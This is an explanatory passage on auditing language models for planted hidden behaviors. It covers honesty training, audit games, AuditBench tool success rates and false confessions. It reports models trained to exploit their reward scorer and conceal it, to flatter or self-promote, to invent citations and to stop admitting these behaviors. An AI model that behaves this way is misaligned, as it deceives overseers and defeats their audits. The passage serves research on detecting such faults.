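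There is some evidence that honesty training carries over to harder questions, as Perez and Long hoped. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also admitted to hidden objectives, which the training hadn't covered. The paper's own method trains a small set of additional weights to report honestly, and switches them off while the model writes its normal answer. Developers can therefore train these weights to flag possible problems as readily as they like without changing the model's normal answers.

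### Audits in which the answer is known

Researchers can measure how well an investigation works by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether other people find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an early example. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its replies, and also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it. Those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team could not access.

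Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviors, such as constant flattery, subtle self-promotion or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half the models on example conversations showing the behavior and half on invented documents describing it. At first, the models often reported their behavior when asked directly. The team considered this unrealistic and trained them not to. So a model can sometimes report a planted behavior correctly, but further training can stop it from reporting a behavior it still has.

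The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the team counted a success if one was right. With 16 investigations per model and tool, the results included:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
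| A helper model gets the model to write users' messages in many settings | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked from outside the network. Steering models toward honesty did badly partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Tools that read or change the network's activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, these tools made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone.

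These figures measure how well one agent used the tools, and a skilled person might do better. In one case, a tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was relevant to the planted behavior, but the agent didn't work out what it meant. The planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a network. An agent could make nine wrong guesses and still count as successful, so its guesses are leads that need checking.

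The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion by chatting alone, which is encouraging for anyone interested in narcissism. It could do this because the models showed these behaviors in ordinary replies. It did much worse when a behavior depended on who was asking. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely discovered this without help. When a helper model got two of these models to write users' messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of the other.

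*Did you lie?* (2026) looked at the opposite error, confessions to behaviors that nobody had planted. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions and to self-promotion on 7 of 40. Two Qwen models confessed to each of these at most once. Suppose a model with the trait confesses 60% of the time. A confession then has a likelihood ratio of 3 if models without the trait confess as often as Llama did (20%), and 24 if they confess as rarely as the Qwen models did (2.5%). The same confession can therefore be weak evidence from one model and strong evidence from another. Some of Llama's confessions may also have been true, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

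### What outsiders can use

Someone outside the company can use some of these methods, but mostly on open models, whose weights anyone can download:

| Method | On an open model | On a commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a habit under different settings | Yes | Yes, but without the training rewards that might explain it |
| Classifying real conversations | Only with conversations that users have shared | The same |
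| Persona vectors | Yes | No, unless the company gives access to activations |
| Training confessions | Yes, with enough computing power | No, but a user can ask for one and check it against the transcript |
| Practicing on planted behaviors | Yes | No, but the practice helps in choosing methods that need only chat |

Anthropic has published its list of values and their frequencies but not the conversations behind them. Public collections such as WildChat, on which Huang and colleagues also tried their classifier, can partly substitute for company records, but the people who share their chats may differ from other users.

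Persona vectors take fairly little computing time. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full set of steering tests takes about ten hours on one graphics processor per trait. But a vector from an open model can't be used to measure ChatGPT, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, including smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B, along with the investigating agent. An outsider can first try a set of questions on these models, whose planted behaviors are known, and count how many of those behaviors the answers fail to reveal and how many other behaviors they wrongly indicate. Questions that do well on this test are a better choice for a commercial chatbot than "Are you narcissistic?"
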